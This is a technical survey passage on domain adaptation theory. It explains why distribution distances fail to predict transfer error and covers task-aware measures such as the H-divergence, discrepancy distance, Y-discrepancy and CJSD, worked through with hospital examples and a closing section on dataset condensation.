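Both examples are consistent with the theory behind these methods. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the input distributions suited to the model class, and the joint error λ, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, λ is 0 on the raw inputs and 1 on the aligned features. Training reduces the source error and the distance, which can be measured during training, while λ rises unobserved. Johansson and colleagues prove more generally that restricting classifiers to a given set of features can lower the distance but never λ.

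Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ with the average disagreement between the two labelling rules, taken over whichever distribution makes it smaller. For the aligned features this disagreement is 1, so the bound permits a target error of 100%. Estimating the disagreement requires target labels, which are unavailable in this setting.

### Alignment when label proportions differ

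In the examples so far, alignment fails because it happens to pair the wrong cases. But if the source and target have different proportions of each label, perfect alignment must cause errors no matter which cases it pairs.

Suppose 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive, but the features have exactly the same distribution in both. A classifier that uses only those features labels the same share p of cases positive in source and target. Its source error is at least |p − 0.5| and its target error is at least |0.9 − p|, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4.

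Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, which also covers features that match only in part. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, the square root of a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which lies between 0 and 1. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d(labels) − d(features))²

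The proof splits the distance between the true source and target labels into three steps: from the true source labels to the source predictions, from those to the target predictions, and from those to the true target labels. The middle step is at most d(features), because applying the same classifier to two distributions cannot move them further apart. Each outer step is at most the square root of the error on that side. With label shares of 50% and 90% and perfectly matched features, the formula gives a minimum of 0.07 for the sum of the two errors, far below the 0.4 from counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. Equal label proportions don't guarantee success either, since in their own shifted example the proportions are equal and the bound is zero, yet the errors add up to 1.

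*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Arjovsky, 2019), uses an example in which 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive to show that alignment can do harm. If only these proportions differ and the classes are easy to separate, a model trained on the source alone works on the target. Forcing the source and target features to have the same distribution makes the model less accurate on the target. Arjovsky puts the resulting target accuracy at 20% at most, but the proportions alone imply a ceiling of 60% for a classifier with no source errors. With matched features, such a classifier labels half the target cases positive, as it does in the source, so at best it is right about that 50% and the 10% that are negative.

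Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four transfers among three standard collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the digits occur in different proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, within about ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. They saw similar declines on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. The decline fits the theory, but the lower bound is too loose to predict its size.

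Johansson and colleagues varied the proportions more directly. They kept MNIST as the source and removed one digit after another from the target. Training on the source alone should work well here, since both sets are MNIST images and the source contains every digit in the target. But DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed more digits. They then froze the learned features and refitted only the final classifier, using target labels. The refitted model did almost as well as one trained entirely on the target. So the features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, and the errors came from how the source-trained classifier used them, much as in the shifted example.

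Alignment can still help despite these results. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier work on transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, which places the digits over random photographs. Models trained only on MNIST scored above 55% on MNIST-M, methods that also used unlabelled MNIST-M images scored above 80%, and models trained with MNIST-M labels scored above 95%. In their own experiments on this pair, DANN helped when the proportions differed slightly, but its advantage over source-only training disappeared as the difference grew.

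### Overlap and invertibility

Johansson and colleagues argue that under covariate shift, the source distribution only has to cover the target, not match it. This means that source inputs must occur with some minimum density wherever target inputs occur. With enough data, a flexible learner can then find the right label for inputs anywhere in the target.

Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the same labelling rule applies everywhere. A target uniform between 0 and 0.1 is far from the source, with a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.45 and a total variation distance of 0.9. But all of its inputs lie in a region with source data, so more source data can push the error on this target towards zero. A target uniform between 0.05 and 1.05 is much closer, with both distances only 0.05, but 5% of its inputs lie above 1, where there is no source data. More source data cannot push the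 error on this target towards zero without an assumption about how the labels continue above 1.

Coverage does not guarantee a low target error when data are limited. The narrow target is ten times as dense as the source between 0 and 0.1, so a source error of 1% could become a target error of 10% if all the mistakes fall there. For the close target, the total variation of 0.05 limits the extra error to five percentage points. The comparison still shows that the distance cannot be used to rank targets by how well a source-trained model can do on them with enough data. Johansson and colleagues give a similar pair of problems in which MMD is smaller for the one with less overlap.

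Instead of the distance, they propose measuring how far the target's probability exceeds the source's in regions where the source density is below a chosen minimum. Their bound on the target risk has three terms. The first is the source risk, reweighted so that inputs common in the target count for more. The second is this excess probability multiplied by the largest possible loss. The third is how much more the information lost by the features hurts performance on the target than on the source.

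Measuring the information term requires target labels. The term is zero if the feature map is invertible, meaning that no two inputs have the same features. In the shifted example, g is invertible on the source and on the target separately, but it maps −0.75 and 1.25, which have different labels, to the same value, 0.25. Requiring invertibility across both domains would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the reason for learning features because, as Johansson and colleagues note, an invertible map cannot create overlap where the raw inputs have none.

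*Learning Conditional Invariances through Non-Commutativity* (Chaudhuri, Georgescu and Dutta, 2024) uses sketches and photographs to illustrate how matching features can lose information. A partial sketch of a dog can look much like one of a giraffe, but colour and texture easily separate the animals in photographs. Features that match across sketches and photographs keep the shared shapes and drop the colour. The paper's method instead maps sketches into the feature space of photographs and leaves the photographs' features intact. It improved on earlier methods by a little over two percentage points at times, so the loss it repairs seems modest on those benchmarks.

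A theorem by Arjovsky bounds the target risk without using the distance between input distributions. It requires that, at every feature value, the training loss is at most e and the distribution of labels differs by at most δ in total variation between any two of the relevant distributions. If the loss never exceeds C, the target risk is then at most e + Cδ, because the expected loss at each feature value can rise by at most Cδ, however often that value occurs in the target. A low average training loss would not be enough, because the target may contain more of the hard cases. The requirement on labels covers distributions for which no labels are available, so in practice it is an assumption about the problem.

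### A rare group

In all the cases above, the error is large on average. A small joint total variation rules that out but still allows severe errors in a small group. Suppose a group makes up the same share s of patients at both hospitals. A loss that counts only the model's errors within that group still lies between 0 and 1, so its mean can change by at most the total variation. The error rate inside the group can therefore rise by at most the total variation divided by s.

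| Group's share of patients | Largest rise in the group's error rate at total variation 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 percentage points |

The last row could describe patients with a pacemaker whose scans all have the opposite label at the target. A model that makes no errors at the source is wrong about every one of these patients at the target, but its overall error rate there is 1%. To guarantee that the error rate for this group rises by no more than five percentage points, the total variation would have to be at most 0.0005.

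Such a change is also hard to detect. Moving 1% of the probability changes the MMD of a Gaussian kernel by at most 0.014, which is less than the 0.047 that the earlier bound allowed for sampling error with 10,000 target examples. A test set of 1,000 labelled target patients would include about ten people from the group, which is enough to reveal the problem only if someone looks at their results separately.

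### Ties between equally good models

Transfer between close distributions can also fail because of how the learner chooses among models that fit the source equally well. In the blood marker example, source patients are at a (negative) and 3a (positive), so every threshold between those points has zero source error. Suppose the target's negative patients are also at a, but its positive patients are at 1.5a. The two hospitals can share a labelling rule, since a threshold of 1.25a classifies every patient correctly. But the midpoint learner chooses 2a and misses all the target's positive patients, an error of 50%. With a = 0.01, the Wasserstein-1 distance and the MMD at bandwidth 1 are both only 0.0075. A learner that chose the lowest threshold compatible with the source would have made no errors.

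The transfer bound also applies to this effect, but the joint total variation here is 0.5, so the bound is at least 1 and does not rule out the failure.

A model can transfer perfectly between distant distributions if the learner happens to choose well among models that fit the training data equally well. In Chen and Selvan's earlier example, training points at −1 and +1 stand in for a target distribution spread evenly between them. The total variation distance is 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.5 and the MMD at bandwidth 1 is 0.37. A learner that places its threshold at the midpoint makes no errors on the target, whereas one that picked a threshold at random between the points would have an average target error of 25%. Chen and Selvan conclude that a small transfer gap at a large distance is a success for the condensed dataset, since the aim was to train a good model rather than to copy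 the target distribution faithfully.

Reducing the distance can even increase the target error. If the positive training point moves from 1 to 0.5, the Wasserstein-1 distance to the target falls from 0.5 to 0.375, but the midpoint moves to −0.25 and the target error rises from 0 to 12.5%. Moving the negative point to −0.5 as well lowers the distance to 0.25 and brings the error back to zero. The midpoint learner makes no errors here at a distance of 0.5, but it misclassifies half the patients in the blood-marker case, where the distance is 0.0075.

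## Theory: discrepancies built around the task

In the blood-marker example, the model fails on half the target patients even though the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.02. The distance doesn't reflect this failure because its test functions change gradually, while the model's loss jumps. Task-aware discrepancies avoid this mismatch by taking their test functions from the task: the models the learner can return, the loss, and sometimes the labels or the learner itself. Using more of the task generally brings a discrepancy closer to the transfer gap but requires more data, and target labels are usually the hardest to get.

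### The model class

Let H be the set of available models, here classifiers that answer 0 or 1. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define the H-divergence between two input distributions as

d_H(P, Q) = 2 · sup over h in H of |P(h(x) = 1) − Q(h(x) = 1)|

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference among only the sets that some classifier in H separates from the rest, so it can never exceed twice the total variation.

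Computing the divergence takes only unlabelled inputs from both distributions, without diagnoses. One marks each input as source or target and trains a classifier from H to tell them apart. If the best classifier has an average error of e on the two samples, and H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, the divergence between the samples is 2(1 − 2e). A classifier that is right 60% of the time gives 0.4, and one that can only guess gives 0. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice people train one in the usual way. A poorly trained classifier makes the distributions look more similar than they are.

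A bound on errors requires a slightly larger collection of sets than the H-divergence uses. The HΔH-divergence has the same formula, but its maximum runs over the sets of inputs on which two models h and h′ in H disagree. For example, if H consists of thresholds on a line, d_H compares the probabilities of half-lines, and d_HΔH compares those of intervals.

This restriction makes a large difference for the "ripple" pair, in which P's density oscillates rapidly around a uniform Q. The total variation is 0.16, because it adds up a hundred narrow bands where P's density exceeds Q's. No interval can include more than one of those bands without also including the bands between them, so half the HΔH-divergence is only 0.0016. If the same threshold rule generates the labels in both distributions, the loss of any threshold model is 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere, and the transfer gap is at most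 0.0032 + ε. The total variation bound for the same models is 0.32 + ε.

The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues states that, for every h in H,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½·d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ

where λ is again the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error for any single model in H. Call the model that reaches it h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the probability of disagreement under Q. Replacing Q with P changes that probability by at most ½·d_HΔH. Under P, the two models disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding these limits gives the theorem.

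When samples replace the distributions, the bound gains a term that depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the term is 0.57 with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 0.07 with a million.

Computing λ requires target labels, however much unlabelled data is available. When two hospitals see the same scans but record opposite labels, the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. The bound then correctly permits a target error of 100%, but only because of λ. In the blood-marker example, ½·d_HΔH and λ are both 0.5, so the bound permits an error of 100%, twice the actual error.

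Methods that align features rely on λ staying small while the features change. In *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) say it is unclear how much non-invertible features raise λ in practice, but they assume it stays small. They also point out that the adversarial network in such methods approximates a divergence measured on the features for its own class of discriminators, which is not the quantity in the theorem.

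A few target labels help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues analyse learners that minimise α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. For any model, this weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½·d_HΔH + λ), so a large divergence is a reason to give the target examples more weight. In their experiments on classifying review sentiment, intermediate values of α did better than using only source data, only target data or equal weights for all examples.

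### What no method can do without target labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm can avoid depending on λ if it has labelled source data and only unlabelled target data. The paper considers three assumptions: the input distributions are similar, some model in the class has a low error on both source and target, and the shift is a covariate shift. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success.

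Even for threshold classifiers on a line, similar input distributions do not guarantee that a model transfers. Let the source inputs be the even multiples of 0.001 between 0 and 2, all with label 0, and let the target inputs be the odd multiples. Every interval contains almost the same share of the source inputs as of the target inputs, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.001. No input occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. If the target labels are all 0, the model "always 0" is perfect. If they are all 1, λ is about 1. A learner receives the same data in both cases. If it assigns label 1 to a share p of the target inputs, its error is p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so its error is at least 50% in one of the two cases.

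Another pair of cases shows why similarity between the distributions matters. Suppose the source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and all have label 0, while the target inputs lie between 2 and 3 and have either all label 0 or all label 1. In either case, some threshold classifies both distributions perfectly, so λ is 0, but the source data can't be used to tell which case holds.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also casts doubt on a popular remedy for covariate shift, which is to give source examples more weight where target inputs are common. It proves that two tasks can have indistinguishable training data even though this reweighting greatly improves the model on one and ruins it on the other. For instance, suppose a learner must choose between "always ill" and "always healthy". In the source data, 60% of patients belong to a healthy group and 40% to an ill group. In the target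 data, 90% of patients have scans very close to those of the ill group, though never identical. Reweighting changes the learner's choice from "always healthy" to "always ill". If the target patients have the same health as the source patients whose scans resemble theirs, the error falls from 90% to 10%. If they are all healthy, it rises from 0 to 100%.

These are worst-case theorems, so they do not show how often real tasks resemble the bad cases. Stronger assumptions do not entirely remove the difficulty. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assume a strong relationship between source and target and a small class of models that includes a perfect one for the target. Even then, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Many of those examples can be unlabelled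 target inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

### The loss

The HΔH-divergence counts disagreements, which suits error rates but not a task such as predicting blood pressure, where the size of an error matters. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalise it to any loss L. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_P[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_Q[L(h(x), h′(x))]|

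For the 0–1 loss, this discrepancy equals ½·d_HΔH. Like the HΔH-divergence, it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, and the estimates converge if the loss is bounded and the hypothesis class is not too complex.

For linear regression with squared loss, the discrepancy distance depends only on the second moments of the inputs, E[x_i x_j]. If each model predicts w·x, with a weight vector w of length at most B, the squared difference between two predictions is ((w − w′)·x)², and the second moments determine its average. The discrepancy distance is therefore 4B² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two distributions' second-moment matrices. For example, on the number line, a distribution with half its probability at −1 and half at 1 has the same second moment as a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3. The discrepancy distance between them is 0, although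 their total variation distance is 1.

That zero applies to differences between linear models, but the real labels may not follow a linear rule. If y = x², the best linear model on either distribution is w = 0, which predicts zero everywhere. Its risk is 1 on the two-point distribution and 1.8 on the uniform one. Training on either distribution gives the same model, so the transfer gap is zero, but the performance drop from the two-point distribution to the uniform one is 0.8.

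Mansour and colleagues also replace λ. Let h_P* and h_Q* be the best models in H on the source and on the target, and let L_P(h, h′) be the average loss between two models' predictions under P. For any symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality (squared loss does not),

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h_Q*) + L_P(h, h_P*) + disc(P, Q) + L_P(h_P*, h_Q*)

If one model is the best on both distributions, with a 10% error on each, this bound limits its target error to 10% plus the discrepancy. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues gives 30% plus the discrepancy, because it adds the source error to a λ of 20%. Like theirs, this bound has an unobservable part, because its last term compares the best source model with the best target model, and identifying the best target model requires target labels. Redko and colleagues therefore also list this bound among those with a term that nobody can estimate from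 the available data.

Mansour and colleagues also study something close to the transfer gap. For support vector machines and kernel ridge regression, they compare the model trained on a source sample with the one the same algorithm would produce from a target sample. They show that the two models' losses at any point differ by at most an amount that depends on the discrepancy between the samples. The result is specific to those algorithms, which penalise complicated functions and so produce models that change only gradually when the training data change.

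### The labels

With labels from both distributions, there is no need to compare models with each other, since one can compare each model with the truth. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, define the Y-discrepancy as

disc_Y(P, Q) = sup over h in H of |R_Q(h) − R_P(h)|

The discrepancy disc_Y(P, Q) is the integral probability metric (IPM) whose test class is exactly the loss class. It is the smallest number that bounds the absolute performance drop of every available model, without a Lipschitz constant or kernel norm as a multiplier. The transfer gap is at most 2·disc_Y(P, Q) + ε.

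In the blood-marker example of a boundary shift, the source has negative patients at a and positive patients at 3a, while the target has negative patients at −a and positive patients at a. A model with threshold t labels patients above t as positive.

| Threshold t | Source error | Target error | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From −a to just below a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
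| From a to just below 3a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3a or above | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Y-discrepancy is 0.5 for every positive a, whereas the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 2a. The performance of the source-trained model, whose threshold is 2a, drops by exactly 0.5. The transfer bound is 1 + ε, twice the actual drop, because it also covers cases where the target-trained model does as well on the source as the source-trained model. Here the target-trained model misclassifies half the source patients.

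When a class is too large to check every model, training can still estimate the discrepancy if there are two labels and the loss is 0–1. Training uses the source data with its original labels and the target data with every label flipped, and looks for the model with the smallest sum of error rates on the two sets. This sum is R_P(h) + 1 − R_Q(h), so the largest value of R_Q(h) − R_P(h) is 1 minus the smallest sum. (If H contains the opposite of each of its models, this also covers differences in the other direction.) Any model that training finds gives only a lower limit on the Y-discrepancy between the two samples, so a weak optimiser will understate it, as with the H-divergence.

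Mohri and Muñoz Medina use the measure for data that change gradually over time, where older examples add information but come from a distribution further from the current one. They assume that the Y-discrepancy between consecutive time steps is at most Δ, and they train on only the most recent m examples. For a class with VC dimension d, their bound is lowest when m is proportional to (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the excess error is then roughly proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the excess error is about half as large.

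Choosing the window this way requires knowing Δ. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) criticizes work of this kind for assuming either that the amount of drift is known in advance or that several samples are available from each distribution, though it also cites two algorithms that adapt to the drift. A hospital with only one labelled patient per day cannot directly measure how far its distribution moved overnight.

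The Y-discrepancy can also be large when the learner's model transfers well, because it is a maximum over all models, including ones the learner would never choose. In Chen and Selvan's example, the training points are at −1 and +1, and a learner that puts its threshold at the midpoint transfers perfectly. The Y-discrepancy is still 0.5, because a threshold just below +1 classifies both training points correctly but is wrong on almost half the target.

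### Models that do well on the source

Several measures from 2019 and 2020 are less pessimistic because they consider fewer models. The proof by Ben-David and colleagues requires a bound on how much the disagreement between h and h* can change from source to target. The HΔH-divergence provides this bound by taking the worst case over every pair of models in the class, but nearly all of these pairs are irrelevant once training has produced a reasonable h.

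Kuroki and colleagues proposed the source-guided discrepancy in 2019, which fixes one model of each pair as the best source model:

sup over h in H of |L_P(h, h_P*) − L_Q(h, h_P*)|

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues fixed one model of the pair as h, the model under study, and took the largest value of L_Q(h′, h) − L_P(h′, h) over all h′. Their margin disparity discrepancy replaces the 0–1 loss in this expression with a loss that rises gradually as a classifier's preference for its chosen label weakens, which makes the discrepancy easier to use in training. The localized discrepancy, from 2020, lets both models vary but includes only models whose source error is at most r.

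Suppose marker values are uniform between 0 and 1 at the source and between 0 and 0.5 at the target, and patients above 0.2 are positive at both. A model trained on the source has its threshold at 0.21, so its error is 1% at the source and 2% at the target. The last column gives the upper limit on target error that each measure implies.

| Measure, with 0–1 loss | Value | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|
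| Discrepancy distance | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Source-guided discrepancy | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Disparity discrepancy of the trained model | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Localized discrepancy, r = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The discrepancy distance is largest for thresholds at 0 and 0.5, which disagree about every target patient and half the source patients, but neither threshold is a good model. The localized version compares only thresholds between 0.19 and 0.21, and their disagreement can rise by at most 0.02.

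This gain depends on h*, the model that does well on both distributions, being among the models that remain. If its source error is above r, the proof fails, and choosing a safe r requires knowledge of the target labels. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) objects more generally that local discrepancies cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation, so learning bounds built on them are of no use to an algorithm. Redko and colleagues also list the bounds for the source-guided and margin measures as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

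In the blood-marker example, the restriction makes the measured part of the bound less informative. With r = 0, the only thresholds left are those between a and 3a, which agree on every patient at both hospitals, so the localized discrepancy is 0. The source-trained model's entire error is now in λ, which is 0.5. The bound has improved from 1 to the correct value of 0.5, but anyone who looked only at the discrepancy would expect perfect transfer.

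### Direction

All the distances in the earlier sections have the same value from P to Q as from Q to P. Transfer often works better one way than the other. Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent, from 2019, measures this with excess risk, which is a model's risk minus the lowest risk in the class on that distribution. Write E_P(h) and E_Q(h) for the excess risks on source and target. The number ρ is a transfer exponent from P to Q if some constant C satisfies

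E_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_P(h) for every h in H

Halving the limit on the target excess requires halving the source excess if ρ = 1 and cutting it to a quarter if ρ = 2.

Let the correct threshold be 0, with inputs between −1 and 1. The source has density |x|, so few of its inputs are near the threshold, and the target is uniform. A threshold at t has an excess risk of t²/2 on the source and |t|/2 on the target, so the exponent ρ is 2 from source to target and ½ in the opposite direction. Suppose a learner with n examples reaches an excess risk of about 1/n on the distribution it was trained on. With 10,000 source examples, it places its threshold within about 0.014 of the correct one, and its target error is about 0.7%. Training on around 140 labelled target examples would give the same target error. A learner trained on 10,000 target examples has an error of only 0.000002% on the source. Total variation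 (0.25) and Wasserstein-1 (0.17) are the same in both directions.

When the exponent is finite, the guarantee improves on the bounds above because more source data can reduce the target excess risk to zero, even if the distributions stay equally far apart. However, it requires that a model which is optimal on the source is also optimal on the target, and Redko and colleagues list a relaxed form of covariate shift and a condition on label noise among the theorem's assumptions. In the blood-marker example, a threshold of 2a has an excess risk of 0 on the source and 0.5 on the target, so no finite exponent exists. The exponent is also hard to measure because it depends on the excess risk of every model in the class on both distributions, including models so accurate that distinguishing them from perfect ones would take an unusually large sample.

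### Labels inside a distance between datasets

Some measures use the labels without referring to a model class or a loss. The optimal transport dataset distance moves labelled examples from one dataset to the other, as a Wasserstein distance does, but adds a cost for changing the label. To compare two labels, it measures how far apart the inputs with those labels are. In its squared form, the cost of moving (x, y) to (x′, y′) is

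|x − x′|² + W₂²(P(x | y), Q(x | y′))

where W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance. This makes it possible to compare tasks whose labels have nothing in common, such as digits and items of clothing.

The flexibility is a drawback when predicting how one fixed model transfers. If two hospitals see the same scans but record opposite labels, label 1 at one hospital goes with exactly the same scans as label 0 at the other, so the distance between those labels is 0. The dataset distance is therefore also 0, although the transfer gap is 1. In the blood-marker example, the optimal plan moves negatives to negatives and positives to positives, and the distance is about 2.8a, or 0.028. The distance still shrinks with a, even though it includes the labels, because the transport cost does not depend on the model's threshold.

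Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, has a different aim, to measure how much of the difference between two datasets lies in the labels once the inputs are known. Pool equal numbers of examples from each and let Z record which dataset an example came from. Mutual information I, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another, then splits exactly into two parts:

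I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The term I(Z; X) measures covariate shift. The term I(Z; Y | X), which Oda calls the conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy (CJSD), measures how much the label reveals about an example's origin, Z, once its input is known. The CJSD is zero under pure covariate shift. Estimating it requires two classifiers, one that predicts Z from the input alone and one that predicts Z from the input and the label. The estimate is the amount by which the second classifier's average logarithmic loss on fresh examples is lower than the first's. It can be too high if the first classifier is poor, and too low if the second is poor.

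If the inputs have the same distribution and each scan has a definite label at each hospital, the CJSD is ln 2 times the share of scans on which the hospitals disagree. For the hospitals that label 8% of scans differently, the CJSD is 0.08 · ln 2, or about 0.055.

In the main comparison, Oda tested ten measures on 202 pairs of synthetic and real datasets to see whether each gave higher values to pairs with concept shift than to pairs with covariate shift. A measure's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen concept-shift pair a higher value than a randomly chosen covariate-shift pair. MMD and a version of the Wasserstein distance, which compare only inputs, scored 0. CJSD scored 1, as did an older estimator of the same quantity based on nearest neighbours. With 64 input dimensions, the nearest-neighbour estimator fell to 0.72, while the classifier-based one stayed at 1 up to 128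 dimensions, and up to 256 with a stronger type of classifier. However, the comparison only tests how well a measure distinguishes the two kinds of shift, and a measure can do that very well without predicting a transfer gap.

When the inputs barely overlap, a CJSD near zero is inconclusive. The two terms of the formula add up to at most ln 2, and if the inputs alone reveal an example's origin, the input term is already ln 2, so the CJSD is zero whatever the labels are. In the blood-marker example, both terms are ½ · ln 2, because the marker value a occurs at both hospitals with opposite labels. If the target instrument read 2.001a lower instead of 2a, no value would occur at both, and the CJSD would drop to zero. The source-trained model would still be wrong about half the target patients. Oda recommends deferring the decision in such cases.

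Oda's criticism of a rival approach also shows how diagnosis and transfer differ. That approach trains a model on each dataset and tests it on the other. In one experiment with an unchanged labelling rule, its score rose from 0.051 to 0.346 as the inputs moved apart, while the CJSD stayed within 0.002 of zero. The rise would mislead someone checking whether the labelling rule had changed, but it reflects extra error that anyone about to use the model on the other dataset needs to know about.

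### The learner

Chen and Selvan define two measures that compare the trained models directly. The value discrepancy is the largest difference between the two models' predictions at any input, sup over x of |h_P(x) − h_Q(x)|. The parameter discrepancy is the distance between the models' parameter vectors. They order the measures as follows:

|transfer gap| ≤ L · value discrepancy ≤ L · C · parameter discrepancy

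The first inequality requires a loss that changes by at most L times the change in the prediction. The two models' losses at each target example therefore differ by at most L times the value discrepancy, and so do their average losses. This inequality applies more widely than the transfer bound because neither model has to be close to optimal. But the value discrepancy is a maximum over all x, including inputs that never occur. In the blood-marker example, with predictions of 0 and 1, the models disagree about every patient whose marker is between 0 and 2a, so the value discrepancy is 1, even though only half the target patients are in that range.

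The second inequality needs more assumptions. Both models must have the same architecture, and a small change in the parameters must change each prediction by at most C times as much. Swapping two hidden units, or doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it, can change the parameters a lot while leaving every prediction the same. Chen and Selvan therefore use the smallest distance between the two models' parameters over all such changes. The two training runs must also share their starting point and random choices, since otherwise their final parameters may not be comparable.

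A threshold classifier has one parameter, its threshold. In the blood-marker example, the thresholds are 2a and 0, so the parameter discrepancy is 0.02, the same as the Wasserstein-1 distance and just as uninformative. The inequality does not help because a hard threshold has no finite C: moving the threshold even slightly can change a prediction from 0 to 1. Real networks usually produce scores that change gradually, but the smallest C that can be proved for them may be enormous, like the Lipschitz constants in the transfer bound.

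Both measures also require the target-trained model. Anyone with that model and some fresh labelled target examples can measure the transfer gap directly. The measures serve mainly as training objectives in dataset condensation, where the large dataset is available and the goal is a small one that leads to similar predictions or parameters.

### When to use a task-aware measure

A task-aware measure adds little when total variation or Wasserstein-1 already gives a useful bound. It is needed when a small shift may move inputs across a decision boundary, when the labelling rule may have changed, or when a standard distance is so large that its bound is uninformative. In the last case, the task-aware measure may show that transfer is safe, as it does for the ripple.

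| Measure | Labels needed | Main computation | What it is specific to |
|---|---|---|---|
| H- and HΔH-divergence | None | A classifier that separates source from target inputs | The model class |
| Discrepancy distance | None | A search over pairs of models | The model class and loss |
| Source-guided and localized discrepancy | Source | Training on the source, then a search over models | The above and the source labels |
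| Y-discrepancy | Both | Training with the target labels flipped | The model class, loss and labels |
| CJSD | Both | Two classifiers that guess the dataset | The labels |
| Value and parameter discrepancy | Both | Training the learner on source and target | The learner and labels |

Measures that need no target labels can bound the target error only with an assumption about λ or a similar term, and the impossibility theorems show that refining these measures cannot remove the need for that assumption. A hospital may be willing to make it if it has good reason to believe that diagnostic standards are the same everywhere, but if it suspects that they have changed, it needs diagnoses from the target.

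Once labeled target data is available, testing the model on it directly usually takes less effort than estimating the Y-discrepancy. The estimate has to hold for every model in the class at once, which takes far more data when the class is large. Estimating it makes sense for someone who will train many models of the same class on the same source, or who has many training sets to compare, as in dataset condensation.

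Task-aware measures also have to be recomputed when the task changes. If two hospitals compare their scans with MMD, they can use the same result for pneumonia, fractures and tumours, though it guarantees little about any of them. The Y-discrepancy needs new labels and a new search for each diagnosis, and another search whenever the hospitals change their model class.

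## Experiments that optimise a small training set to match a large one

In dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of a few synthetic images until they can stand in for a large training set. Researchers then train a new model on the synthetic images alone and test it on real ones. They give the size of the synthetic set in images per class. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten classes of small photographs with 5,000 training images each. At 10 images per class, 100 synthetic images replace the 50,000 originals.

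Here the synthetic set is the source P and the real data are the target Q. Many of the algorithms choose P by minimising a discrepancy between P and Q, so the experiments test fairly directly whether a small discrepancy produces a good training set.

These experiments cannot reduce total variation below its maximum of 1, however useful the synthetic images are, because none of the ten is identical to a real image. Only weaker distances can become small. The algorithm also optimises the images to minimise one particular discrepancy, so they may still differ from the real images in ways that discrepancy does not measure. Patients at two hospitals are not selected this way, so failures that appear here may be rarer between naturally collected datasets.

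### Matching features

The simplest method passes both sets through a network with random weights, averages the features within each class, and moves the synthetic images until the averages agree. It repeats this with many random networks. For each class, *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (2023) gives the quantity to minimise as

E_θ |mean of f_θ over P − mean of f_θ over Q|²

where f_θ(x) is the vector of features that a network with weights θ computes for image x.

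For one network, this compares only two means. Averaging over networks turns it into something richer. Let x and x′ be images from P, and y and y′ images from Q. Expanding the square gives the average of f_θ(x)·f_θ(x′), plus the average of f_θ(y)·f_θ(y′), minus twice the average of f_θ(x)·f_θ(y). Averaging over θ then replaces each dot product with

k(x, y) = E_θ[f_θ(x)·f_θ(y)]

and the result is the squared MMD with k as its kernel. Chen and Selvan stress that this identity is exact. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation*, object that such methods use a linear kernel and so match only means. That is true of the features in any one network. But when the networks are nonlinear, k is not linear in the pixels, so the averaged objective can also respond to differences beyond the mean image.

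The average difference over random networks can be much smaller than the maximum. If one random network in 1,000 gives mean features that differ by 1 between the two sets, and the others show no difference, the squared MMD is only 0.001. The transfer bound requires a limit on the loss of every model that training might return, and a trained network is very unlike a typical random one. Its loss may have a large norm in the space of this kernel, or lie outside that space.

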